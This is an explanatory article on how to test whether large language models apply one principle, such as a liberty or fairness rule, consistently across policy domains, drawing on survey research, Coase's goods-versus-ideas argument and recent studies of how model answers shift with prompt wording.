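# Do AI systems apply the same principle consistently across policy domains?

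## What it means to hold one principle across policy domains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about drugs, taxes, policing and migration for very large numbers of people. Researchers have measured the political slant of those answers for several years, mostly by giving models questionnaires written for voters. A narrower question is whether a model applies the same principle when the subject changes. If it does, a consideration that settles a question about drugs also counts in a question about wages or credit.

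Suppose a user asks a model whether the law should let adults take a recreational drug with a known risk of addiction. The model says yes, because competent adults may decide for themselves which risks to run. The user then asks whether the law should let adults take out a loan at 300 percent interest, with the full cost stated in plain language on the first page. The model says no, because people need protection from choices that could ruin them. Many people would give both answers, but the reason for the first seems to apply equally to the second question, and the model has dropped it without explanation.

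The case is invented, but questionnaire results give a reason to test it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reports how five models, including GPT-5.2, answered the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. All five were on the left of the economic axis in English, Spanish and French. On the social axis, which covers authority, individual freedom and social norms, 14 of the 15 placements were libertarian. Roughly, the answers favoured more freedom in private life and more state intervention in the market. These scores don't show that any model abandoned a principle, because they combine answers to 18 economic and 43 social statements that weren't written so that one principle would apply equally to all of them.

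### Principle, domain and application

A principle is a general rule about which considerations count for or against an action or policy, such as "competent adults may take risks that fall mainly on themselves." It therefore implies verdicts on particular cases. A policy domain is an area of public decision, such as taxation, policing, health, speech or migration. There is no official list of domains. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) sorted statements from European voting-advice questionnaires into eight policy categories, including law and order, migration, environmental protection and the welfare state.

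Application is the step from the principle to a verdict in one case, and it requires facts, such as whether the borrower is competent and who bears the loss if the loan goes bad. Two people who share a principle can still disagree about a loan because they disagree about these facts. One person can also reach different verdicts in two domains without abandoning the principle if there is a relevant difference, meaning a fact that justifies a different verdict under the same principle. If the lender had hidden the true cost, for example, the borrower would not have chosen the risk in the way the drug user did, and a believer in free choice could consistently ban the loan.

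Someone can also be inconsistent by endorsing a rule in general and ignoring it in a particular case. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of models, using the name Nunes and colleagues gave it in 2024, "moral hypocrisy". So a model's agreement with the sentence "adults should be free to take risks" is poor evidence of how it will answer questions about loans.

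### Four things that go by the name of consistency

Much of the confusion in this area comes from one word doing four jobs.

Reliability means giving the same answer to the same question when wording, order or sampling changes. Sampling matters because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a similar test, in which Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, with paraphrases and with translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models of that time gave fairly stable answers overall, but much less stable ones on contested topics such as euthanasia. The model in the opening example could pass such a test perfectly by answering yes to twenty wordings of the drug question and no to twenty wordings of the loan question. Reliability still matters to an investigator,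 because a verdict that changes with the phrasing cannot count as evidence for or against any principle.

Even-handedness means treating left and right alike, and developers openly ask for it. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see its model Claude as fair. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise calls for thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions without any particular agenda. But a model can be even-handed and still apply a principle inconsistently across policy domains. For example, it might write equally strong essays for and against legalizing drugs, and for and against banning costly loans, yet favor allowing the drugs and banning the loans when a user insists on a recommendation.

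A model has a steady leaning if it takes the same political side from issue to issue. Ceron and colleagues count this as one possible mark of a political "worldview", which they distinguish from a political bias, where a preference on a single policy is enough. Models often have a steady leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their positions vary across issues about as little as those of strong partisans, and less than those of the typical survey respondent.

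People easily mistake a consistent political leaning for a consistent principle. In the drug and loan examples, a scoring key, the rule that codes each answer, could count both legalizing drugs and banning the loan as left-wing, even though only the ban restricts people's choices.

| Rule behind the answers | Allow the drug? | Allow the loan? | Side under the scoring key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults may run their own risks | Yes | Yes | Left on drugs, right on loans |
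| The law should shield adults from ruinous risks | No | No | Right on drugs, left on loans |
| Answer as the left does | Yes | No | Left on both |
| Answer as the right does | No | Yes | Right on both |

A model can look politically consistent on these two questions only if it applies neither principle about risk. If an audit finds a model "consistently left-wing", the same pattern of answers may therefore fail a test of the liberty principle.

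A model that permits the drug and forbids the loan might be following a different principle, for instance that the law should favor the weaker side, which is the drug user against the police and the borrower against the lender. Party loyalty could produce the same two verdicts, so distinguishing the two explanations requires further cases in which they would lead to different verdicts.

The remaining sense, and the one at issue here, is applying the same principle across domains, so that a relevant difference explains any difference in verdicts. This is narrower than coherence as *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) defines it. The paper requires an agent's values in one choice to fit with its values in another, so that an observer can predict one from the other, and treats this as a condition of trust. Such predictability is valuable, but a loyal partisan can be very predictable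 too. Someone who knows that a model answers as the left does can predict its verdict on loans even if the model has never applied the same view of risk to both cases.

### Where a model's positions come from

A model first learns to predict how texts such as books, news articles and forum threads continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires a model to simulate the many kinds of people who write, including their goals, styles and temperaments. On this view, a model at this stage can continue a libertarian's column on drug law as easily as a consumer advocate's column on lending, and it has no position of its own to reconcile. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it is sensible to discuss that character's values but riskier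 to ascribe values to the underlying network, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

The choice of training examples can change an assistant's positions substantially. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained identical copies of a small model, Llama-3-3B, on different collections of example requests and responses, then asked them about immigration and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral reply by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15, while the probability of a neutral reply barely changed (0.01). Most of the shift came early in training.

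Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average mix of supportive, neutral and opposed replies on that topic. This is a sensible measure, and it also shows how a model can acquire positions one subject at a time. Nothing in the procedure requires the replies on immigration to share a rationale with the replies on, say, abortion. They will share one only if the training examples did, or if the model generalised that way.

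Developers try to supply something more general through a model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. One example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic gives a crucial role in training, according to a passage quoted in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Researchers can find out how far such a document shapes answers about rents or policing by questioning the model.

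Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to having values. According to Ajayi and colleagues, some regard language models as text generators with no evaluative core, while others hold that stable values emerge as models grow. Cross-domain consistency can be tested without resolving this dispute. To say that a model holds a principle is to say that its answers match what the principle implies, including in cases where a rival rule would imply something else. This doesn't require the model to have any inner conviction, and the pattern may hold only in some contexts. On the economic axis, where zero is the centre, GPT-3.5 scored -5.65 in English and -0.87 in French, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues decline to treat such scores as stable preferences.

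### How well people's opinions line up

We should know how well people meet this standard before we fault a model for failing it. In the classic work, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined constraint as how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. For example, an observer who knows that someone opposes expanding Social Security might try to predict whether they also oppose steeply progressive taxes.

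You can often predict a politician's opinion on one issue from their opinion on another. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of voters, using a coefficient on which zero means no association. The coefficient between pairs of domestic issues averaged .53 for the candidates and .23 for the voters. The candidates' opinions on a domestic issue and a foreign one were also slightly more closely associated (.25) than the voters' opinions on two domestic issues.

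Converse argued that logic explains little of why people's beliefs go together. A few people combine ideas into systems, and everyone else receives the result as a package, learning *what goes with what* without necessarily learning *why*. The Shakers' package, for example, combined celibacy, plain dress and common property with an enthusiasm for labour-saving machines. Packages also change over time. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. Beliefs can therefore show high constraint without sharing an underlying principle. Converse also pointed to surveys in which Americans supported freedom and tolerance in general but abandoned them in specific cases. He thought people held both opinions honestly and had never connected them.

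Language models learn from text full of these packages, and GPT-4o at least has learned them. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults about 64 statements and found links between quite distant topics. For example, agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 (on a scale from -1 to +1) with agreement that more guns are bad for society. GPT-4o's estimates of these correlations tracked the human pattern well but exaggerated it, with many bunched near -1 and +1. This finding concerns the model's predictions about other people, not its own answers, but it shows that a model can have an exaggerated picture of which attitudes go together that it could draw on when it answers.

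American data dominated this research for decades, but the United States is unusual. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined nine international survey programmes with 23 national election studies and placed 1.14 million people on common scales. In the 83 countries with enough data to compare individuals' social liberalism with their economic left-right position, the median within-country correlation was -0.015. In a typical country, you can infer almost nothing about someone's economic views from whether they are socially liberal.

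The correlation varied widely around that median. It reached +0.70 in the United States, where social liberals tend to be on the economic left, and +0.46 in Canada, but only 19 of the 83 countries exceeded +0.1. In Austria it was -0.47, meaning that socially conservative people tended to be on the economic left. Converse's claim that constraint is a trait of the politically attentive held in countries where constraint existed. Among Americans, for example, the correlation rose from +0.15 in the least interested third to +0.54 in the most interested.

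The economic scale is the study's least secure measure, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, because in many countries it rests on a single question about redistribution. Noisy measurement pulls correlations towards zero, so some national correlations are probably understated. But noise would not turn a worldwide positive relationship into a mixture of signs, and slightly more than half the countries had negative correlations. Correcting for average measurement error moved the median only to -0.021.

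Ibrahim and colleagues apply this to language models. An actor whose social and economic positions are unrelated is typical by world standards and looks incoherent only when compared with Americans. So a model that is left-wing on welfare and conservative on family life violates no general human norm. A model that is left-wing on both matches one national pattern, which does not show that it reasons well.

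The correlation does not show how principled people are, either. A country split between people who would allow both the drug and the loan and people who would forbid both would show a strong negative correlation between social liberalism and left-wing economics, even though every citizen applied one principle throughout. A country of party loyalists would show a strong positive correlation, and a mix of the two populations could show one near zero. The correlation also cannot be computed for a single model, because one social score and one economic score make only one point. Evidence that a model holds a principle has to come from its own answers to many pairs of cases on which that principle bears in the same way.

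## Stating the principle and writing matched cases

An investigator can write matched pairs only after stating the principle precisely enough to determine a verdict on each case. A single word such as "liberty" is not precise enough. Rent control, for example, limits a landlord's freedom to set a price and protects a tenant's freedom to stay in their home. A model could oppose or support it in the name of liberty, so neither answer would count against the claim that the model values liberty.

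Academic definitions of liberty don't remove the ambiguity. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, and some versions include liberty. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes this concern as resentment towards people who dominate others and restrict their freedom. A lender who charges 300 percent interest could easily provoke that resentment. But if liberty means the absence of legal prohibitions, a law that bans the loan threatens it.

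### A liberty rule and five cases

A conditional rule is easier to test because it states when a verdict follows. *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) derived verdicts this way from general statements about democracy, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. People who pay no taxes are citizens, and a city referendum on a tax-funded project decides government policy, so people who pay no taxes should have a vote in it. Anyone who accepts the statement but rejects the conclusion must either dispute one of those facts or admit an exception.

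Under a liberty rule of the same kind, the state may not forbid a competent adult a choice whose risks fall mainly on that adult. The rule applies only if the adult is competent, the risks fall mainly on that adult, and the choice is a real one, which requires knowing roughly what is at stake. It excludes only prohibition, so the state could still tax the drug, require a warning label, or impose a three-day wait before the loan is paid out.

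The table applies the rule to five cases. Under the rule, the state may not forbid the choice in any of them. The last three columns give facts that would excuse a ban, because each removes one of the conditions.

| Case | The choice | Harm to others | Lack of capacity | Lack of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Taking a drug at home despite a known risk of addiction | The drug often makes users violent | The user is in withdrawal and cannot refuse | The seller hides the strength |
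| Gambling | Betting one's savings at published odds | Half the savings belong to a spouse | The gambler has a compulsion | The casino misstates the odds |
| Helmets | Riding a motorcycle bareheaded | Falling riders endanger other drivers | The rider is drunk | The rider has never heard that helmets prevent injuries |
| High-interest loans | Borrowing at 300 percent with the cost on the first page | Relatives become liable for the debt | The borrower has dementia | The contract hides the fees |
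| Unlicensed services | Hiring a dentist who admits to having no licence | Dirty instruments spread infection to other people | The patient is delirious | The dentist shows a forged diploma |

Before seeing any answers, the investigator has to write down which differences between cases would justify treating them differently. Otherwise the investigator can always find some difference between drugs and loans afterwards, and no answer could count as a departure from the principle.

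A reason for making an exception also has to apply wherever the same fact is present. A model might defend helmet laws because taxpayers cover injured riders' hospital bills. That is a reasonable argument about harm to others, but taxpayers also cover the bills for many overdoses. If the model counts this cost for motorcyclists but not for drug users, it is still being inconsistent, in its exceptions rather than in its rule. Likewise, someone who thinks a tenant facing eviction is too desperate to choose a loan freely should ask whether a person with chronic pain is too desperate to choose a drug freely.

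The rule applies only when all its conditions hold. A loan with hidden fees fails one of them, so the rule neither forbids nor requires a ban. A model's support for banning that loan therefore does not show that it follows the rule. The informative cases meet every condition but still make a ban tempting.

Small mismatches between cases can produce different answers for reasons unrelated to principle. For example, many bans target sellers, and a person could consistently think that the law should jail drug dealers but leave users alone, and close down lenders but leave borrowers alone. An investigator who asks about *using* drugs and *offering* loans would wrongly record this view as inconsistent. Both questions should concern the same side of the transaction.

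The size of the risk should match too. The investigator can state that one drug user in twenty becomes addicted and one borrower in twenty goes bankrupt, but whether addiction is worse than bankruptcy is partly a question of values. No pair matches perfectly in severity, which is a reason to write many pairs, some with the worse outcome in the drug case and some with the worse outcome in the loan case.

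None of this requires the rule to be correct. Many thoughtful people reject it and would ban both the drug and the loan. In their study, Prothro and Grigg called an answer incorrect only in the sense that it conflicted with the general statement, and they accepted that there might be good arguments for that answer.

### Fairness and harm avoidance

People use "fairness" for at least three rules. Suppose a city has a relief fund after a flood. Equality gives every flooded household the same sum, need gives the most to the households with the least left, and desert might give the most to those who had paid towards flood defences. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that psychologists' recent revisions of moral foundations theory also split fairness, into equality and proportionality (reward in line with merit or contribution).

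A testable version of the principle would be that a public body sharing out a benefit should give priority to those who would be worst off without it. This puts the poorest flooded households first for relief, the sickest patients first on a waiting list and homeless families first for public housing. For university places it favours applicants with the fewest other prospects, which many people would resist because they think marks should decide. A model that allocated flood relief by need and university places by what applicants deserve would be applying two different principles. There might be a good reason for the difference, for instance that universities exist partly to train the most able, but that reason would have to appear in the model's answer, and it would then also apply to other selective training.

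The rule should also include how much weight it carries. Nunes and colleagues imagine someone who says equality of opportunity and reward for merit are the only or most important moral aims, but staunchly opposes inheritance taxes. They call this hypocrisy because large inheritances undermine both aims. In a footnote, they concede that there are other grounds for allowing inheritance, and that the charge depends on the person treating equality as absolute or nearly so. Someone who values equality alongside family ties or property rights can oppose the tax without contradiction.

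To state a principle of harm avoidance, the investigator must decide whose harm counts, how to treat unlikely harms, and whether failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether to approve a medicine that will save a hundred patients and kill ten others through side effects. The regulator should approve it if failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, but may be right to refuse if causing a death is much worse. In migration policy, the most important decision is whose harm counts, because a rule that counts only residents gives no weight to migrants who drown on the way.

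One explicit rule would be that the government should choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, counting foreigners the same as residents and deaths from inaction the same as deaths from action. Under this rule, a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths, whether the policy concerns a dam, a drug or a border.

Without such a rule, it is hard to know what a general description of a model means. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that models generally test as consequentialist and averse to harm, and that they often put fairness first. It also cautions that these results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. A model that approves the medicine and a model that refuses it could both be called "harm-avoidant."

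### Coase's puzzle about goods and ideas

The five liberty cases are fairly easy to compare because each involves an adult taking a personal risk. Commerce and speech are much harder to compare. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, the economist Ronald Coase (1974) asked why people trust the government to regulate commerce but not speech.

Coase thought that most of the Western world accepted this division, and that it relied on opposite assumptions about the same people. People assume that officials are competent and well-meaning when they regulate goods, that consumers choose badly, and that producers need supervision. For ideas, they assume that officials are inept and have bad motives, that consumers can tell truth from falsehood, and that publishers serve the public. Advertising is especially awkward for this division because the government may suppress an opinion in an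 advertisement that it could not suppress in a book.

He then applied to speech the arguments with which economists usually justify regulation:

- **Externalities**, meaning costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Someone who spreads a harmful idea does not compensate the people it hurts, and someone who spreads a valuable one does not collect what it is worth.
- **Consumer ignorance.** Coase found it hard to believe that the public judges economic and social policies better than it judges food.
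- **Fraud.** Newspapers and politicians make many false statements, yet people would dismiss out of hand a Federal Political Commission modelled on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising.

By these standards, he argued, the case for intervention is much stronger for ideas than it generally is for goods.

Coase argued that the same considerations apply in every market but carry different weights in each, so the best policies will differ. Under this principle, anyone who wants different policies for two markets must name a relevant difference between them. He left his fellow economists three consistent positions. If the government is as incompetent as people assume when they discuss speech, it should regulate goods less. If it is as capable as they assume when they discuss goods, it should regulate speech more. If the truth lies in between, it should regulate goods less and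 perhaps speech more.

Coase attributed the double standard to self-interest. Intellectuals make their living in the market for ideas, so they exalt it and want no one to regulate it. As evidence, he pointed out that American newspapers, so protective of their own freedom, had hardly questioned the federal regulation of broadcasting in forty-five years. This may explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong, an objection Coase anticipated.

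One good reply is that an official who regulates soap usually has little personal stake in the outcome, while an official who regulates speech may be deciding whether people can criticize that official. Someone could therefore hold a single principle, that regulators deserve less trust when a rule would protect them, and reach different verdicts on soap and speech. Coase's partial answer was that special interests influence regulators in every market. The reply also justifies protecting less speech than its defenders usually want, since it applies much better to an attack on a minister than to a diet book.

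Another reply is that a country needs open debate to correct its mistakes. Debate can reveal that a country regulates milk badly and lead it to change the law, but regulating debate badly damages the country's means of finding out. Coase mentioned the argument that democracy needs free speech, and he answered that an activity's importance is no reason to exempt it from regulation, since food and shelter are vital too. His answer addresses the claim that speech is important, but not the claim that people need free speech to discover their mistakes about everything else, including food.

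Other comparisons support Coase. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Polluting Words* points out that anyone can tell when a television doesn't work, whereas bogus ideas are harder to spot. The law professor Geoffrey Stone (2011), in *Ronald Coase's First Amendment*, also recounts that Coase could find no principled basis in the usual defences of free speech for protecting advertisements less than other speech. Most novels, like soap advertisements, don't criticize officials, so the lack of such criticism alone can't justify giving advertisements less protection than novels.

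The liberty rule cannot settle this dispute, because the risks of speech often fall on other people. A model that relied only on that rule would have a stronger reason to protect gambling than to protect a speech that might start a riot. A defender of free speech needs another principle, and an investigator comparing speech with commerce has to state it.

American constitutional law contains a similar split. In *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law against filled milk, which is skimmed milk with a cheaper fat added. FindLaw traces the rational basis test to this case. Under that test, a law on ordinary commercial transactions is constitutional if it has a rational basis. But in the opinion's fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested that some other laws might deserve stricter review, including those that conflict with specific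 constitutional rights or target minorities. He also raised, but did not decide, the question of whether stricter review should apply to laws that restrict the political processes by which citizens get bad laws repealed. That concern is close to the argument about correcting mistakes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Carolene Products Footnote Four* describes the footnote as an early sign of the Court's shift from mainly protecting property to protecting other individual rights.

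The footnote is about how closely judges should examine a law, not whether the law is wise. A person could believe adults should be free to buy clearly labelled filled milk and still think that Congress, not the courts, should decide. So an investigator should ask a model what the law *ought* to be. A model asked whether a ban is constitutional in the United States may accurately describe a legal double standard that it would not recommend.

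### Comparing an abstract principle with concrete cases

One way to test for consistency is to ask about a general principle and then about specific cases that fall under it. Prothro and Grigg did this with registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with general statements about democracy, majority rule and minority rights. On ten specific cases, agreement never reached 90 percent.

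On the referendum question, more than three quarters of voters in both cities said only taxpayers should be able to vote on tax-funded projects. At least 94.7 percent had endorsed an equal chance for every citizen to influence policy, so about 70 percent or more must have given both answers.

Prothro and Grigg considered the objections that the cases might not follow from the principles and that voters might have understood the questions differently. They thought the logical connection was virtually self-evident, but they conceded that different interpretations had affected the results. They inferred that people who would silence a Communist speaker were reacting to Communism and not to free speech. *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (Femia, 1979) later challenged the study on theoretical and empirical grounds. The general statements also contained no exceptions, so many voters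 may have agreed with "every citizen" as a slogan while holding a more qualified view.

Nunes and colleagues applied this design to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, language models that are now several generations old. In each run, the model completed a questionnaire about abstract values and rated 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The researchers then checked how well the questionnaire scores predicted the ratings. The scores mostly explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the models' ratings, and never much more than 10 percent, compared with 17 to 38 percent in an earlier study of people.

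This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems. The comparison treats each run of a model as a separate human participant, which Nunes and colleagues admit is an imperfect analogy. People have different values, so those who care most about fairness can also be those who condemn cheating most, whereas runs of one model may differ mainly by chance. A model that always valued fairness highly and always condemned cheating could produce the same low figures, because its scores on both measures would be nearly constant and a constant score cannot predict anything.

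The runs differed, and answers within each instrument tended to rise and fall together. But that could happen if a model that starts with high ratings keeps giving them. The cases were also about personal conduct, so they provide little evidence about tax or policing.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that 14 models had separate patterns of internal activity for concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Strengthening or weakening those patterns could shift the models' moral judgments. A model can evidently distinguish fairness from loyalty, but this doesn't show whether it applies the same rule of fairness to both taxes and hospital beds.

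### Filling one template from several domains

A template keeps the wording fixed and changes only the subject. For the liberty rule, it might read: "A competent adult knows that [choice] carries a one-in-twenty risk of [loss], and nobody else will bear the loss. Should the law forbid it?" The investigator fills the blanks with choices and losses from drugs, lending, gambling and other domains. If the verdicts differ, the surrounding wording cannot be the reason.

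*IssueBench* (2025) combines thousands of templates with 212 political issues to measure which way models lean on each issue. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also uses a fixed format, with 450 policy dilemmas in five domains, from welfare to diplomacy, and one left-leaning and one right-leaning response to each dilemma. These designs make it easy to compare domains, but they don't isolate a principle, because a model could take the same political side throughout.

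In *IssueBench*, models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues that divide the American parties. Either party loyalty or a principle could produce that pattern.

A fixed template may suit some subjects better than others, and the people or models that classify the answers may find some subjects harder. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compares templates with prompts that a language model wrote, and uses three other models to judge the political stance of each response. Agreement among the judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was .91 for templated prompts overall but .60 for those about Russia and Ukraine. The study uses majority votes to limit the effect of disagreements, but an apparent difference between two domains could still partly reflect how hard the answers are to classify. An investigator should therefore use several templates and read a sample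 of answers from each domain.

### Choosing issues that divide a political camp

Another way to separate principle from party is to choose issues that divide people in the same political camp. Nikolaev (2026) built such a dataset in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, using issues that are actively debated in developed countries and on which a reasonable person could take either side. For example, Germany and New Zealand have legalized and regulated sex work, while Sweden criminalizes buying it. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still relies on its own. Models answer on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, so they cannot support both.

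Nikolaev found that models rarely declared themselves neutral and were often incoherent, but agreed with one another remarkably closely when they did take a stance. Similar training data might explain that agreement. A simple rule of siding with the left would not readily explain it, because the left has no single position on these issues.

Such issues form matched cases only if they meet the rule's conditions. Sex work between consenting adults can fit the liberty rule if the investigator specifies that nobody is under coercion and that the risks fall on the participants. Nuclear power does not fit, because an accident would harm neighbours who never chose the plant. An investigator can combine the two approaches by keeping only the issues that meet the rule's conditions, then choosing some where the rule's verdict is popular on the left, some where it is popular on the right, and some where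 each side is divided internally. A model that follows the rule should give the same verdict in all three groups, while one that follows a party should change its verdict between the first two.

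## Telling a change of principle from an unstable answer

A model that allows the drug and bans the loan may have switched principles, or it may have no settled answer about the loan and might allow it if asked again in slightly different words. Anyone who asks each question only once can't tell these two explanations apart.

An unstable answer is most easily mistaken for a change of principle when a model's answers are steadier in one domain than in another. Suppose a model leans towards allowing the choice in every case, but bans it 5 percent of the time in medical cases and 35 percent of the time in financial ones. An investigator puts 100 matched pairs of cases to the model once each. In about 33 pairs, the model will allow the medical choice and ban the financial one (0.95 × 0.35), and in about 3 it will do the reverse (0.05 × 0.65). The investigator could conclude that the model stops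 respecting free choice when money is involved, even though it leans towards allowing the choice in both domains.

This line of criticism began with the Political Compass, the questionnaire that Levy Yeyati and colleagues also used. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the questionnaire to language models and found that none had conclusively shown that the answers would stay the same if the prompt changed. They then varied only the phrase that introduced each statement. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

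Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten phrasings. A model's overall leaning can therefore be fairly stable even when many of its individual answers are not, and a test of principle depends on those individual answers. Röttger and colleagues recommended making "local rather than global claims", meaning claims about how a model answers in a particular setting.

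### Seven checks, in order

| Check | What the investigator changes | What a changed answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated sampling | Nothing | Chance in how the model picks its words |
| 2. Paraphrase | The wording, but not the meaning | Dependence on particular words |
| 3. Negation | "Should forbid" becomes "should not forbid" | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing, or a missed "not" |
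| 4. Option order | The order and labels of the answers | A preference for a position or a letter |
| 5. Forced choice against free text | Whether the model has to pick an option | A side that the model took only because of the format |
| 6. Response length | How much the model writes | Priorities that shift as the answer grows |
| 7. Language | The language of the question | Associations from texts in one language, or a bad translation |

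Repeated sampling comes first because it provides the baseline for the other tests. If a model answers identical questions differently a fifth of the time, a paraphrase that changes a fifth of the answers has had no visible effect.

The later checks are harder to interpret because they change the task as well as the presentation. If a question about rent control is asked in German, the answer may reasonably draw on German law, which could be a relevant difference, unlike a preference for option A.

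### Repetition and paraphrase

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero can hide an unstable answer, so it doesn't replace repeated sampling. The model will nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. But if it is split 55 to 45 in favor of allowing the loan, it will allow it every time until some trivial rewording reverses the answer, and then it will ban the loan every time.

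Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured this effect. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other features, and split the variation in the scores into two parts:

total variation = average variation within one prompt + variation between the average scores of different prompts

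For the four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the first part and increased the second, while the total stayed about the same. An investigator who uses temperature zero therefore needs more paraphrases.

Paraphrasing questions changed some models' answers much less than Röttger and colleagues' results would suggest. Moore, Deshpande and Yang also gave 165 people the controversial American questions from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), the 8,000-question study behind the Stanford HAI article. The large models of that time were at least as consistent as these people across paraphrases and across related questions on the same topic.

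Answers on contested topics could be very unstable. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for related questions on euthanasia and 0 for those on women's rights. Some of this instability may be reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal. But it means an investigator also has to match cases by how contested their topics are. If the drug cases come from settled debates and the loan cases from fierce ones, the loan answers will probably vary more, whatever principle the model follows.

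### Negation, and the gap between finance and medicine

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 14 dilemmas from seven domains. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store." If disagreeing with the second statement counts as supporting the robbery, the American commercial models supported it 40 percent of the time with the first wording and 98 percent with the second.

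Their sensitivity index, which runs from 0 to 1, is the gap in support for an action between the wording that gets the most support and the wording that gets the least. It averaged 0.65 in finance, 0.63 in both business and military cases, and 0.36 in medicine. Such differences between domains could make unstable answers look like a change of principle. However, the index reflects more than the effect of negation, because two of the four wordings also added a goal and a condition, such as "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store."

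The gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy numbers is always above zero, even for a perfectly steady model. Elkins and Chun therefore simulated how large the gap would be if wording had no effect, and all 16 models had a larger gap than that. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the models' sensitivity to wording.

Someone can coherently reject both statements about the robbery by thinking that robbing the store is permissible but not required. Only one of the 198 responses that human coders read took that position, so it explains very little here. Policy questions can avoid this problem, because the law either should forbid the loan or should not. A coherent model's rates of agreement with those two statements should add up to about 100 percent. A model that agrees 80 percent of the time with the first and 70 percent of the time with the second is mostly agreeing with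 whichever statement it is given.

### Option order and forced choices

A tendency to pick the same option whatever the question can look like a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a respondent who always picks the first option on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from -10 to +10. They reversed the order of the answers, then their labels, then both, and averaged the results so that such tendencies would cancel out.

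After averaging, however, a model that ignores the content of the questions lands in the centre and looks moderate. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, was close to the centre, but its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as coin flips would. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, about 70 percent of answers pointed that way. Likewise, a model that allows the loan in half of all runs may be weighing a close case or guessing, and someone has to read its reasons to find out.

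Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to hold a position it doesn't have. When Röttger and colleagues gave models the four options without insisting that they pick one, even the most compliant model failed to give a usable choice about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these unusable answers, 63 percent argued both sides. If a model answers the drug question plainly but hedges on the loan, forcing it to choose makes a difference in confidence look like a difference in principle.

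Elkins and Chun had people read the explanations to check how often the agree-or-disagree format misclassified responses. Of 102 responses that the format counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those opposed it. GPT-4o-mini could not replace the human readers because, although it recognized clear support and clear opposition well, it never classified a response as uncertain or as a refusal.

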